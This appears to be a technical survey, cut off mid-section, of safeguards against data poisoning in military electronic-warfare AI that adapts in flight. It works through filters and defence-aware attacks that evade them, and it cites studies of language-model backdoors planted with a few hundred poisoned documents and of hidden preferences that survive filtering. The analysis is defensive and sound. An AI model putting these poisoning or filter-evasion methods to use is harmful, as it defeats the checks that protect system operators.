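# Safeguards for military AI that adapts during a mission under adversarial manipulation

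## How systems adapt during a mission and how an adversary can steer them

In-mission adaptation occurs when a fielded system changes its own learned parameters or stored knowledge during an operation, using data it gathers in that operation. Its main military use is in electronic warfare, in which one side operates radars and radios and the other tries to detect, jam or deceive them. A jammer may have only seconds to identify an unfamiliar radar signal and find an effective countermeasure. However, an enemy who controls part of what the system senses can supply data chosen to make it learn something harmful to its owner, which machine-learning researchers call poisoning.

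Engineers have proposed several safeguards: screening data before the system learns from it, using learning rules that resist bad data, proving mathematically how much damage an attack could do at worst, limiting how far the model can change, reverting to an approved version, requiring human approval of changes, and testing the learning process itself. Judging them requires knowing how the system learns, where an adversary can interfere with that learning, and how much damage attackers have done in experiments.

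### Why electronic warfare systems learn in the field

Traditional jammers and warning receivers rely on a library. Analysts collect recordings of known emitters (an emitter is anything that transmits), engineers prepare a response to each, and the equipment looks up the match in flight. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, argues that these designs are failing in modern engagements because events move too fast, the signal environment is too complex, and they cannot handle an emitter that nobody has recorded.

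Haigh, an engineer and co-author of a textbook on electronic warfare with AI, explains the difficulty by comparing radio systems with teams of robots. A robot has perhaps dozens of actuators, works in a world that engineers can model fairly well, and rarely meets an exception. A single radio transceiver can have more than a thousand controllable parameters, must observe and decide in milliseconds or less, may take in a petabyte of data a minute, and routinely meets exceptions. Useful examples can be scarce even with this much data. A threat using a rare radar mode may destroy the aircraft before the receiver has observed that mode twice, so Haigh wants systems that can learn from a single observation. They must do so on board, with limited power and computing, little or no connection to other platforms, and little human supervision.

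Haigh makes the point about timing more strongly in an undated lecture abstract, where she says that electronic warfare systems cannot wait until after the mission to learn, or learn under human supervision. *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, an undated Shephard news report, says she told a panel that novel emitters can be lethal in under a minute. Haigh is arguing from engineering requirements. Her slides contain no trial comparing a learning jammer with a library-based one against the same unfamiliar radar, so they show why designers want in-mission adaptation but not how much it helps.

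Such a system compares the effect it expected from a countermeasure with the effect it observed, and revises its choice for next time. One of Haigh's charts covers six environments and nine countermeasures. The system measures a few of the combinations directly and estimates all the others from them. This lets it learn from little data, but it also means that a false measurement can also distort the estimates for countermeasures the system has never tried. To allow fast learning, Haigh suggests training a deep neural network before the mission and retraining only its last layer in flight.

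Retraining between missions is slower. After an aircraft returns with its recordings, analysts check and label them, engineers train a new version of the model, testers examine it, and someone approves it for the next flight. Poisoned data can still get through, but people have time and several chances to catch it before the new model is used. Adapting during a mission removes most of that time and human review.

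Haigh names no system in service that already learns during a mission. She presents the fully cognitive system as a goal and advises developers to approach it in small steps, starting from plain lookup. A modest form of adaptation is much older. At the panel that Shephard covered, Haigh objected to colleagues who would never let AI make decisions in the field, and pointed out that the Kalman filter is machine learning. This filter, a standard tracking tool, updates an estimate, such as a target's position, with every new measurement. It arguably differs from a classifier that learns during a mission in how long the changes matter. The filter's estimate loses its importance when the track ends, whereas a classifier that has changed how it separates hostile from harmless signals applies that change in every later encounter.

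If a system learns in flight, an enemy can poison it during the battle and benefit within the same minute. Legal and policy writers have mostly considered other kinds of poisoning. Samuel White, in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), treats poisoning as primarily a pre-conflict activity, in which a state corrupts training data long before anyone uses the resulting system. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) describes data corruption as a military strategy that the spread of AI analysis makes possible, and starts from decision-support systems such as the US military's Maven.

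### The update loop

All the learners discussed here fit one line of notation. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write it as

θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t)).

Here θ(t) stands for the model's parameters after t observations, z(t) for the next observation, and F for the update rule that computes new parameters from the two. F also contains settings that the designer fixes in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each observation changes the parameters. The starting parameters θ(0) are the validated baseline, which testers examined and approved before the mission.

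If the system does not adapt, θ stays at θ(0) and the test results describe the model in use. Once it adapts, nobody has tested the model that acts after a thousand observations. A bad observation continues to affect the model because it changes θ(t+1), which feeds into later updates. Electronic warfare also creates a feedback loop through the enemy, because the parameters determine which countermeasure the jammer transmits, and the enemy's reaction becomes the next observation.

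Each proposed safeguard acts at a particular place.

| Place in the loop | Safeguard | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| z(t), before the update | Data sanitization | The system removes suspicious observations |
| Inside F | Robust learning rule | The rule limits how much bad observations can change the parameters |
| F and every θ it can reach | Certificate | A proof caps the damage from any attack within stated limits |
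| θ(t+1), as it leaves F | Parameter bound | The system restricts which parameters change, how fast, or how far from θ(0) |
| Between θ(t+1) and its use | Approval gate | An authorised person accepts or rejects the change |
| The model in action | Runtime assurance | A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified backup |
| θ(t), after the damage | Rollback | The system discards learned changes and restores an earlier version |
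| F, before the mission | Testing of the learning process | Testers examine how the rule behaves on many streams of data |

These safeguards differ in speed as well as in where they act. Screening, robust rules and parameter bounds can run on every observation. An approval gate has to wait for a person, which is hard to reconcile with Haigh's argument for having in-mission adaptation at all. Rollback can be fast, but it helps only after a person or system has detected that the learning went wrong.

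### How an enemy reaches the loop

An attacker can poison a learning system without breaking into the computer it runs on. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. The attacker has no "write" permission, so he cannot alter the data already stored, but he has "append" permission, so he can send new traffic for the system to learn from.

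Anyone within range can send signals to a radio receiver, since it is designed to receive signals from strangers. An enemy can transmit, change waveforms, set up decoys, or respond misleadingly when jammed. Misleading responses matter a great deal for a jammer that evaluates its own countermeasures by observing their effect, because the enemy produces that effect. Encryption and access control protect the computer but do not prevent any of these actions.

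An adversary's influence depends on how much of the learning data it controls and what values it can insert. The share of the data it controls is called the contamination rate, ε. In Bose and colleagues' model, each observation comes from the adversary with probability ε and from the honest source otherwise. The model also restricts the adversary to a permitted set of values, which may reflect how the system rescales its inputs or the adversary's wish to evade an outlier detector.

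Adversaries also differ in what they know when they choose the poisoned data. A static adversary picks all of it in advance, while a dynamic adversary watches how the system changes and chooses the next observation accordingly. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which dynamic attacks were more powerful, and they assume their own adversary can see every parameter up to the present moment. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but argue that a worst-case bound should not depend on keeping secrets and that attackers can infer a model's hidden parameters from its outputs alone. Kloft and Laskov reason similarly from Kerckhoffs's principle, a maxim of cryptography that a security mechanism should remain safe even when the opponent knows how it works.

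A real enemy is unlikely to see the system's parameters. But a jammer has to transmit, and an enemy radar crew can infer something about what it has learned from the techniques it chooses. The crew is therefore better placed than a static adversary but worse placed than the all-seeing adversary in the proofs. A defence that holds against the all-seeing adversary also holds against this crew, but one tested only against static attacks may not.

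### A one-number example

The smallest useful learner estimates a single number. Suppose a receiver tracks some property of a signal, say its frequency relative to a reference, whose true value is μ. It starts with an estimate θ and after each observation z applies the rule

θ ← (1−η)θ + ηz,

where η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 the new estimate is nine parts old estimate and one part new observation. Bose and colleagues obtain the same rule, with an optional extra term, as the simplest illustration of their framework, and a Kalman filter that follows one slowly drifting number under steady noise settles into it as well.

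If the honest observations scatter evenly around μ and a share ε of the data sits at distance r from μ, all on one side, the average observation is μ + εr. Since the rule computes a running average, its estimate settles, on average, εr away from μ. With ε = 0.05 and r = 10, the error is 0.5.

The learning rate η does not affect that result. If the estimate starts at μ, its average error after t observations is εr(1 − (1−η)^t), which approaches εr whatever the value of η. The learning rate determines how quickly the error approaches that limit and how much the estimate fluctuates around it. The estimate covers half the distance in about 7 observations at η = 0.1 and in 69 at η = 0.01. A single poisoned observation moves an accurate estimate by ηr, which is 1 unit at the faster rate and 0.1 at the slower. Lowering the learning rate therefore slows the drift and makes the estimate smoother,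 but if the attack lasts long enough the average error still approaches 0.5.

Because the estimate shifts by εr, limiting the adversary to a small share of the data does not guarantee a small shift unless r is also limited. If the adversary can send values at distance r = 1,000, controlling five per cent of the data lets it move the estimate by 50.

The effect of that limit depends on whether it is measured from the true μ or from the system's current estimate. If every poisoned value must lie within 10 of the true μ, the adversary gains nothing on average by watching the system, because he can do no better than send μ + 10 each time. But a real system has no access to μ and can only screen new data by their distance from its current estimate. A dynamic adversary can then keep sending values 10 above the estimate as it moves. The honest data pull the estimate back, and it settles εr/(1−ε)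 above μ. With ε = 0.05 that is 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 under the fixed limit. With ε = 0.5 it is 10 instead of 5, and it grows without bound as ε approaches 1.

Kloft and Laskov analysed this moving-target attack, and their results show that adaptability can make a learner easier to manipulate. They recount an earlier finding by Nelson and Joseph that when a learner remembers everything it has seen, the number of poisoned observations an attacker needs grows exponentially with the intended shift, because each new observation counts for less than the one before. A changing environment calls for a fixed-size memory, and the number then grows only in proportion to the shift. If the memory starts with 100 observations and the attacker supplies all the incoming data, moving the average by five times the acceptance distance takes roughly 14,700 observations when the memory keeps growing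 and 500 when its size stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov also found that capping the attacker's share of the traffic puts a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain.

Whether such a cap exists in electronic warfare depends on what the system is learning. A receiver that builds a general picture of the spectrum picks up civil radars, friendly aircraft and many other sources, so the enemy's share may be small. A jammer learning about one unfamiliar enemy radar gets every observation from the enemy. For that task ε is 1, there are no honest data to correct the estimate, and μ has to mean something like "what this radar will do when it matters", which only its operators know. Much of the theory of robust learning assumes an honest majority, and that assumption looks weakest in this case.

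### Measured attacks on models that adapt in use

Most of the published measurements come from civilian image recognition. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled data it receives during use, for instance so that a classifier trained on clear photographs can also classify foggy ones. Many methods adjust the model to a batch of images before classifying them, so a hostile image can change how the model classifies other people's images in the same batch. The usual benchmarks are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which contain artificially degraded images in 10, 100 and 1,000 categories respectively.

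Wu, Jia and colleagues' *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) presents the Distribution Invading Attack, which assumes a well-informed attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the benign images in the batch. By controlling 5% of a 200-image batch, the attacker forced one chosen benign image into a chosen wrong category in 93–99% of trials on ImageNet-C, across six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, controlling 5% of the batch worked in only 23–26% of trials, and the attacker needed 20% to succeed in more than 80%. When the attacker aimed for general disruption, controlling 10% of the batch raised the error rate on benign ImageNet-C images from 43–48% to 70–79%, depending on the method.

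An attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters can still do damage. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tests an attacker who knows which adaptation method the system uses and prepares poisoned images without querying the system. Ten of these images cut one model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%, but the attacker controlled the whole input stream while they arrived. When poisoned batches made up about 20% of the stream, the accuracy of models using TENT, a widely studied adaptation method, fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on the test images.

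Cong and colleagues also tested whether a poisoned model recovers. After 500 unpoisoned images, its accuracy on blurred pictures returned to about 66%, whether it had taken in 50 poisoned images or 500. When the 500 unpoisoned images came first and 500 poisoned ones followed, accuracy ended at 44%. As in the one-number example, newer data displaced the effect of older data, whether or not the older data was poisoned. This is reassuring for a photo service, but an aircraft under fire may not get 500 unpoisoned observations in time to recover.

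An operator might notice a drop in accuracy. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) tests an attack designed to avoid that warning by making the system misclassify only inputs that carry a mark the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method, the later parameters or anyone else's inputs, and controls a share of the batch that varied between tests. The attack succeeded on 67–97% of marked inputs, compared with less than 4% when there was no attack, and the overall mix of predicted categories stayed close to normal. Finer statistics did drift, such as the model's confidence and how consistently it classified altered copies of an image, so the attack is hard to detect but not invisible. If it carried over to signal classification, a receiver would misclassify the emitter the enemy had chosen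 and work well on everything else.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, think the field has overstated the danger. They object to assuming that attackers can read other users' data or the model's current parameters, or can attack before adaptation has begun. Under stricter rules, versions of the two 2023 attacks raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 18.3% to only 20.1% (Wu and colleagues' attack) and 21.7% (Cong and colleagues'). Su and colleagues' own attacks, designed under the same rules, raised it to about 36%. The effect varied widely between adaptation methods. TENT's error rose from under 20% to 74%, while that of two more elaborate methods, CoTTA and ROID, rose by less than three points when the poisoned data was evenly spread. CoTTA was less resilient on ImageNet-C, where an older attack with unevenly spread poisoned data raised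 its error from 62.5% to 72.4%.

In the same experiments, a model that never adapted had an error of 43.8% on CIFAR-10-C. The adapting models had a lower error on average, even under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-100-C, however, their error under the strongest attack was 53.7%, compared with 46.2% for the fixed model. Whether adapting under attack is better than not adapting therefore depends on both the attack and how badly the fixed model performs in new conditions.

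All of these experiments used images, in batches that pool data from many users, so their results apply only loosely to a jammer. A jammer's enemy would usually know less about the model than Wu and colleagues' attacker does, but might control far more of the data than 5 or 10%. The experiments do show that an attacker can steer ordinary adaptation methods through their inputs alone, and that the measured damage varies widely with the method, the data and the attacker's knowledge.

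### How to grade the evidence for a defence

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because they record only what happened and an opponent could do something different. For large neural networks, though, experiments are often the only evidence available. Evidence that a defence works comes in five kinds, with the first four ordered from strongest to weakest.

1. Proof under stated assumptions. In the one-number example, if at most 5% of the data is hostile and none of it lies more than 10 from the truth, no attacker can push the average error above 0.5, however clever he is. An enemy defeats such a guarantee by stepping outside the assumptions, so they need as much scrutiny as the mathematics.

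2. Survival of defence-aware attacks. Here the testers know exactly how the defence works and design an attack to defeat it. Survival shows that capable people tried and failed, which is worth a good deal, though somebody else may succeed later.

3. Survival of fixed attacks, which their designers built without the defence in mind. This is much weaker. Nguyen and Nguyen found that averaging a model's parameters over time cut the success of their attack to about 13%. A simple change to the attack, not even one tuned to that defence, brought it back to about 41%.

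4. Expert judgement. Engineers who have built such systems may know of constraints that no benchmark includes, but their opinion does not measure how a defence performs against an opponent.

5. Field record. This stands apart from the other four, because its worth depends on who was on the other side. Years of service against an enemy who never attempted poisoning reveal nothing about poisoning, and a successful attack of the quiet kind might leave a clean record behind it. A record of known attempts that failed would be strong evidence, but the armed forces that hold one have good reason to keep it secret.

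## Screening incoming data before the system learns from it

Data sanitization removes suspicious observations before they reach the update rule. A filter gives each observation z a score s(z) for how unusual it is, and the system learns from z only if the score is below a threshold τ. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain the reasoning behind this defense in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Poisoned data that closely resembles clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants an effect has to send data that looks different, and a filter can look for the difference.

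Legitimate data can be unusual too, so every filter discards some of it. In Koh and colleagues' set-up, the defender decides beforehand what fraction to discard, for example the most unusual 5% of each class, so when there is no attack, all the discarded data is legitimate.

### How the main filters work

The simplest filter averages the system's examples of each class, such as each type of radar, and rejects an observation that lies too far from its class's average, or centre. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins two class centres, because a signal can be unusual in many ways that are irrelevant to its class. Both filters need a class label for each observation. In flight there is usually no analyst to provide one, so the system has to use its own classification, and if that is wrong, the filter compares the observation with the wrong centre.

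A nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from a new observation to its kth most similar observation, rather than to a centre, and rejects the new observation if that distance is too large. Koh and colleagues use k = 5. The filter suits a radar with several modes, because its signals form separate clumps and their average falls in the empty space between them. But an attacker can supply the neighbours himself. If he sends six nearly identical signals, each has the five close neighbours required to pass.

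Reconstruction-error filters learn a compressed description of normal data. They compress and rebuild each new observation, then reject it if the result differs too much from the original. Koh and colleagues test a linear version, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most and scores an observation by how much of it lies outside them. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input, can learn more complicated patterns. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies autoencoders that monitor industrial sensors and raise an alarm when the error stays above a threshold for a whole time window. Because these detectors retrain on the readings they receive, an attacker can train one to accept a false water level it would originally have flagged, provided each poisoned reading along the way also escapes detection.

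Reject on Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters, screens each new observation by its effect on the model's accuracy. The defender keeps a trusted set of correctly labelled examples, trains one copy of the model with the new observation and one without it, and compares their accuracy on the trusted set. If the observation lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the system rejects it. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), this method completely blocked dictionary attacks, in which an attacker fills spam with ordinary words so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail. Attacks aimed at one particular message by someone who knew part of its contents were much harder to stop.

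*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found a similar limit when it tested Reject on Negative Impact against attacks on Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones. The method generally worked against attacks that raised the overall error rate, but it missed most of the poisoned samples that each did only a little harm. A version designed to look for damage to the attacker's specific target missed most of them too, so an attacker can get around either test by making each sample less harmful.

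A low learning rate has the same effect. In the one-number example, it reduces the harm from each poisoned reading, so each one looks less harmful, but a long attack eventually causes just as much error.

The trusted set is also a problem for a jammer, because it can contain recordings of known radars but none of an unfamiliar one. Data that teaches the system something false about the unfamiliar radar may not change its accuracy on the known ones, so the test would accept that data.

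The trusted data used for comparison must also be clean. *SAGE* (2026) describes earlier tests of five defences that compare new data with a verified clean set. All five failed once an attacker had poisoned less than 1% of that set. Recordings that testers checked before the mission are a reasonable choice, though they go out of date as conditions change, and recordings gathered on arrival are riskier. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers a network of radio receivers that learns to rate how likely transmitters are to be hostile, and notes that hostile transmitters could alter their behaviour while the network is collecting its first training data.

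### What a filter permits in the one-number example

In the one-number example, a filter that accepts only readings within r of the true value μ limits the average error to εr. A real system doesn't know μ, so it has to centre the filter on its current estimate, which lets the error settle at εr/(1−ε). The second formula holds only while the honest readings still pass the filter.

At ε = 0.5 the estimate settles r above μ. If the honest readings all lie very close to μ, they are then at the edge of the range the filter accepts. Once the attacker supplies more than half of the accepted data, the estimate moves further than r from μ and the filter begins to reject the honest readings as anomalies. From then on the system learns only from the attacker, and each poisoned reading moves the estimate by another ηr, without limit.

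Noise in the honest data makes this tipping point come sooner. While the estimate is still much less than r from μ, the filter starts rejecting honest readings on the far side of μ, which would have pulled the estimate back most strongly. If honest readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the learning rate is small, the estimate runs away when the attacker controls about 44% of the incoming data for r = 10, and about 33% for r = 3. A tighter filter therefore reduces the damage from a weak attacker but fails at a smaller share of poisoned data.

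The same filter can also reject sudden, genuine changes. If the enemy switches to a new radar mode and the true value jumps from 0 to 20, a filter with r = 10 rejects every correct reading, and the estimate stays at 0 indefinitely. But an attacker who supplies all the data can gradually move the estimate to a false value of 20 in 20 readings at η = 0.1, by always submitting a reading 10 above the current estimate.

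### How much damage gets past the filters

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any attacker could cause after a filter had removed the outliers. They studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and combined a centre-distance filter with a slab filter. They first gave the filter the true centres of both classes, which no real filter could have.

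With that advantage, the filter protected two sets of images well, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean ones, no tested attack raised the error above 4%. The calculated limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals.

A classifier of film reviews was much easier to attack. Poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised its error in judging whether a review was favourable from 12% to 23%, even though the filter still used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion, so the attacker had many ways to construct harmful examples that passed the filter. This suggests that a radar classifier that uses a handful of measured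 pulse properties should be easier to protect than one that learns from thousands of raw signal samples, although none of these experiments used radio signals.

Steinhardt and colleagues then made the filter realistic by estimating the class centres from the incoming data, including the poison. With 5% poison or less, they could still show that the image classifiers were safe. With 30%, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the animals. The attacker put nearly all the poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre of a class and rotated the slab until it contained points that the original filter would have rejected. A filter centred on the current estimate fails in the same way in the one-number example.

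Koh and colleagues then tested five filters: centre distance, slab, nearest neighbour, reconstruction error, and one that discards points the model fits badly. The filters stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed three new attacks to get past the filters by grouping the poisoned points closely together and searching for the most harmful positions that would still pass. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron rose from 3% to 24%, and error on the film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

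The filters had a perfect record until Koh and colleagues designed an attack to defeat them. This is the clearest example of why surviving fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. However, the attacker had advantages that an enemy radar crew would lack. It knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test examples, and it attacked a linear model trained on all its data at once. The filters were also fully automatic, and some of the poisoned data that passed them might have looked strange to a human expert.

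More recent work suggests that filters cannot detect some poisoned data. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a language model instructed to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The effect survived 11 defences, including a filtering model given an exact description of the attack and another model that rewrote every answer. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison chose correctly among five options only about 30% of the time.

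In most of these experiments the attacker had poisoned the entire dataset, which would be unrealistic for most civilian systems. But a jammer learning about a single enemy radar gets all its data from the enemy. It is unknown whether radar signals could carry this kind of hidden influence. The mechanism may depend on the enormous number of ways to phrase an answer, and a simple radar pulse can vary in far fewer ways.

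### Filters that keep learning

A filter for in-mission adaptation usually has to adapt too, or it will keep comparing new signals with an outdated picture of the environment. The detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed accepts anything within a fixed radius r of a moving centre. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data and the detector accepts all legitimate data, the centre's average displacement cannot exceed ν/(1−ν) in units of r, the same limit as in the one-number example.

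The displacement therefore has a ceiling for any ν below 1, as long as honest data keeps passing. The defender needs that ceiling to be low enough to keep the attack outside the boundary. An attack D radii outside the boundary succeeds only if the attacker supplies at least D/(1+D) of the data. Kloft and Laskov applied this formula to real web traffic and 20 types of exploit, which lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside. The attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They simulated the hardest case, for which the formula gave 15.2%, and the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

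The theory matches the experiment impressively well, but it assumes that the honest data stays the same on average. Kloft and Laskov's detector keeps updating because real traffic changes, and an electronic warfare system keeps updating because the enemy changes. If that average is moving too, the formula no longer shows how much of the total movement the attacker caused. Their more general analysis also allows the filter to reject some honest data, and relies on an alarm that resets the detector when the filter rejects too much.

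Kloft and Laskov also compared rules for discarding old observations: remove the oldest, a random one, or the one most similar to the new one. An attacker with full control could move the centre steadily under every rule. In simulations with many features, discarding the most similar observation was less secure than simple averaging, even though it keeps the memory varied. On the real web traffic, an attacker with full control succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the stored observations.

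Alternatively, engineers can build the filter from clean data before the mission and keep it fixed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses fixed centre-distance and slab filters, assuming the attacker knows how they work but cannot alter them. Under some combinations of threshold and class positions, the attacker cannot steer the learner to the model he wants, however much data he sends. Under others, he can get as close to it as he likes, and each extra decimal place of precision takes only a fixed number of additional observations. Engineers could check in advance which case applies to a given filter, at least for the simple models in the analysis. However, a fixed filter cannot adjust to genuine changes in the data.

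One test of a learning filter does involve radio. Satellite receivers can recognise a transmitter by its fingerprint, the small imperfections its hardware leaves in the signal, and some systems update the stored fingerprint as new messages arrive. *SATversary* (2025) shows that an attacker can move the stored fingerprint step by step until the system accepts a different transmitter as genuine. This worked even for a randomly chosen fingerprint that belonged to no transmitter in the dataset. A stealthier version of the attack failed in the example shown because it reached a point with no suitable next step. It may succeed where the acceptance threshold is looser, and an attacker could also start with the stealthier version and switch to the original only when it gets stuck.

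### How much poison has to get through

No filter catches everything, so a filter's value depends on how much harm the remaining poison can do. In the one-number example, the error is proportional to the attacker's share of the accepted data. If ε is 0.05 and a filter removes 95% of the poison, that share falls to about 0.26%, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.026.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case where the proportion of poisoned training data hardly mattered. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for the study, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every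 model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model and is closer to what a field system does. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, a filter that stops 95% of them only forces the attacker to send 20 times as many.

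The figure of 250 documents should not be applied to a jammer. Souly and colleagues studied text and trigger phrases, and their smallest model is probably far larger than most classifiers that must run on an aircraft's limited power. Their experiments also trained whole networks, whereas a field model might update only its last layer. An observation in a radio system doesn't correspond neatly to a document either. If a receiver treated every pulse as a separate example, a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would supply 250 examples in a quarter of a second.

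Draganov and colleagues found the opposite rule for their own attack. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the percentage mattered and the number didn't. One possible explanation is whether clean data contradicts the poison. Honest frequency readings directly correct false ones, since both are about the same quantity. But clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so more of it does little to teach a model how to respond to the phrase. (It does have some effect, as Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.)

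If that explanation is right, the constant-number result is most relevant to attacks that train a model to respond wrongly to an unusual marker, like the one Nguyen and Nguyen tested on image classifiers. An enemy could choose a pulse pattern that no other emitter uses, and even many civil and friendly signals would then provide little protection. Until someone tests this on small signal classifiers, it would be prudent to limit both the number and the share of observations from any one source.

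### Telling a new emitter from a planted one

All the filters described so far that look for unusual data share a problem that better tuning can't fix. Electronic warfare systems adapt to deal with emitters that nobody has recorded, but a genuine new radar and an enemy decoy set up to mislead the system are both unlike anything in the library. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) describes unknown-emitter detection as finding signals that deviate from every known profile, and it puts novel, spoofed and adversarial sources together in that category.

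The kind of detector that data sanitization uses to discard unusual signals can also be used to select them for learning. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) presents a system that recognises drones by their radio signals. It separates unknown signals from known ones, groups similar unknowns into clusters, and learns each cluster as a new type of drone, while retraining on old examples so that it does not forget the types it already knows. An enemy who transmits a consistent false signal would produce the kind of tight cluster that this system learns as a new type.

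Suppose that one in ten unfamiliar emitters is planted, and that the filter flags 95% of the planted ones and 95% of the genuine ones. Then one in ten of the flagged emitters is planted, the same proportion as before filtering. A flag therefore shows only that an emitter is unfamiliar. Raising the threshold lets in more emitters of both kinds, and lowering it keeps more of both out.

Waiting for more data is not much help either, because the enemy can send several examples as easily as one. It also conflicts with Haigh's aim that these systems learn from a single example, since a nearest-neighbour filter with k = 5 cannot accept a new kind of signal until it has received at least six.

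*TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data that combines images and text, argues that poisoned samples are hard to hide because together they must make a large enough change in what the model learns, and an attacker who suppresses that change weakens the attack. This is a good argument when the defender expects the model to stay roughly as it is. But a genuine new radar should also cause a large, coordinated change in what a jammer learns, so the size of the change does not distinguish poisoned data from data about a new radar.

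A more promising defence is to use evidence that the enemy finds hard to fake. Several receivers can work out where a signal came from by comparing when it reached each of them. Two aircraft 30 kilometres apart should receive a pulse no more than 100 microseconds apart, since light takes that long to travel between them. A supposed airborne radar should move at a speed an aircraft can reach. An infrared camera might show whether there is a vehicle where the signal seems to originate.

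Suppose a check of this sort passes 95% of genuine emitters and 20% of planted ones. Among the emitters that pass, the planted share drops from 10% to 2.3%. Three such checks, if they fail independently, reduce it to about 0.1%, but also reject 14% of the genuine emitters. If the trick that gets a planted emitter past one check also gets it past the other two, the planted share is about 2.5%, slightly higher than with one check, because the two extra checks reject only genuine emitters.

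The sources must therefore be independent, and having many of them doesn't guarantee that. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines. They made files on which all 13 engines gave the wrong verdict. Detectors trained on those verdicts misclassified about 92% of the attackers' chosen targets, and the best of six poisoning defences reduced this only to about 82%. The attackers could submit files to the engines and see the results, which an enemy usually can't do with an aircraft's sensors. Still, the result shows why it matters whether one opponent can influence all the sources, however many there are. For example, three receivers that pick up the same transmission can help establish where it came from, but they can't confirm that its content is true.

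Physical checks work best against signals that misrepresent their origin, such as a transmitter on a hill imitating an aircraft, and are much weaker against physically real decoys. If the enemy parks a truck with a working transmitter where a radar could plausibly be, the location, timing and infrared image are all consistent. The decoy then passes about as often as a genuine radar would, and the planted share returns to one in ten.

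Checks on the origin of data have a similar limit. Digital signatures protect data shared between aircraft by proving that a friendly receiver made a recording and that nobody has altered it since. However, they cannot show that the enemy was behaving normally during the recording.

The hardest case is a genuine radar whose crew behaves deceptively. They might use a mode they don't intend to use in combat, or pretend that a jamming technique has worked so that the jammer learns to rely on it. The radar is in the right place and every measurement of it is accurate, so only evidence about the effect of the jamming would expose the deception, such as a missile guided by the radar still following the aircraft. A separate missile-warning sensor could provide that evidence, but only after the enemy has fired.

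Locating an emitter by comparing arrival times also requires communication between platforms, and Haigh expects these systems to have little or none. A single aircraft can instead compare bearings as it moves, but it may not have enough time. The case for physical cross-checks rests mostly on engineering judgement, which the previous section ranks below any kind of adversarial test. That case is strong for false locations and impossible movements but weak when the enemy is willing to deploy real equipment.

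## Learning rules that limit the influence of bad data

A filter has to accept or reject each observation, and an attacker can exploit either kind of mistake. A robust learning rule instead uses all the data but limits how much any one observation, or any small group of them, can change the model.

### Means, medians and clipped updates

In the one-number example, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by 0.05r, so the shift is unlimited if r is unlimited. Now suppose the honest readings follow a bell curve around μ with a variance of 1, and the system uses the median instead.

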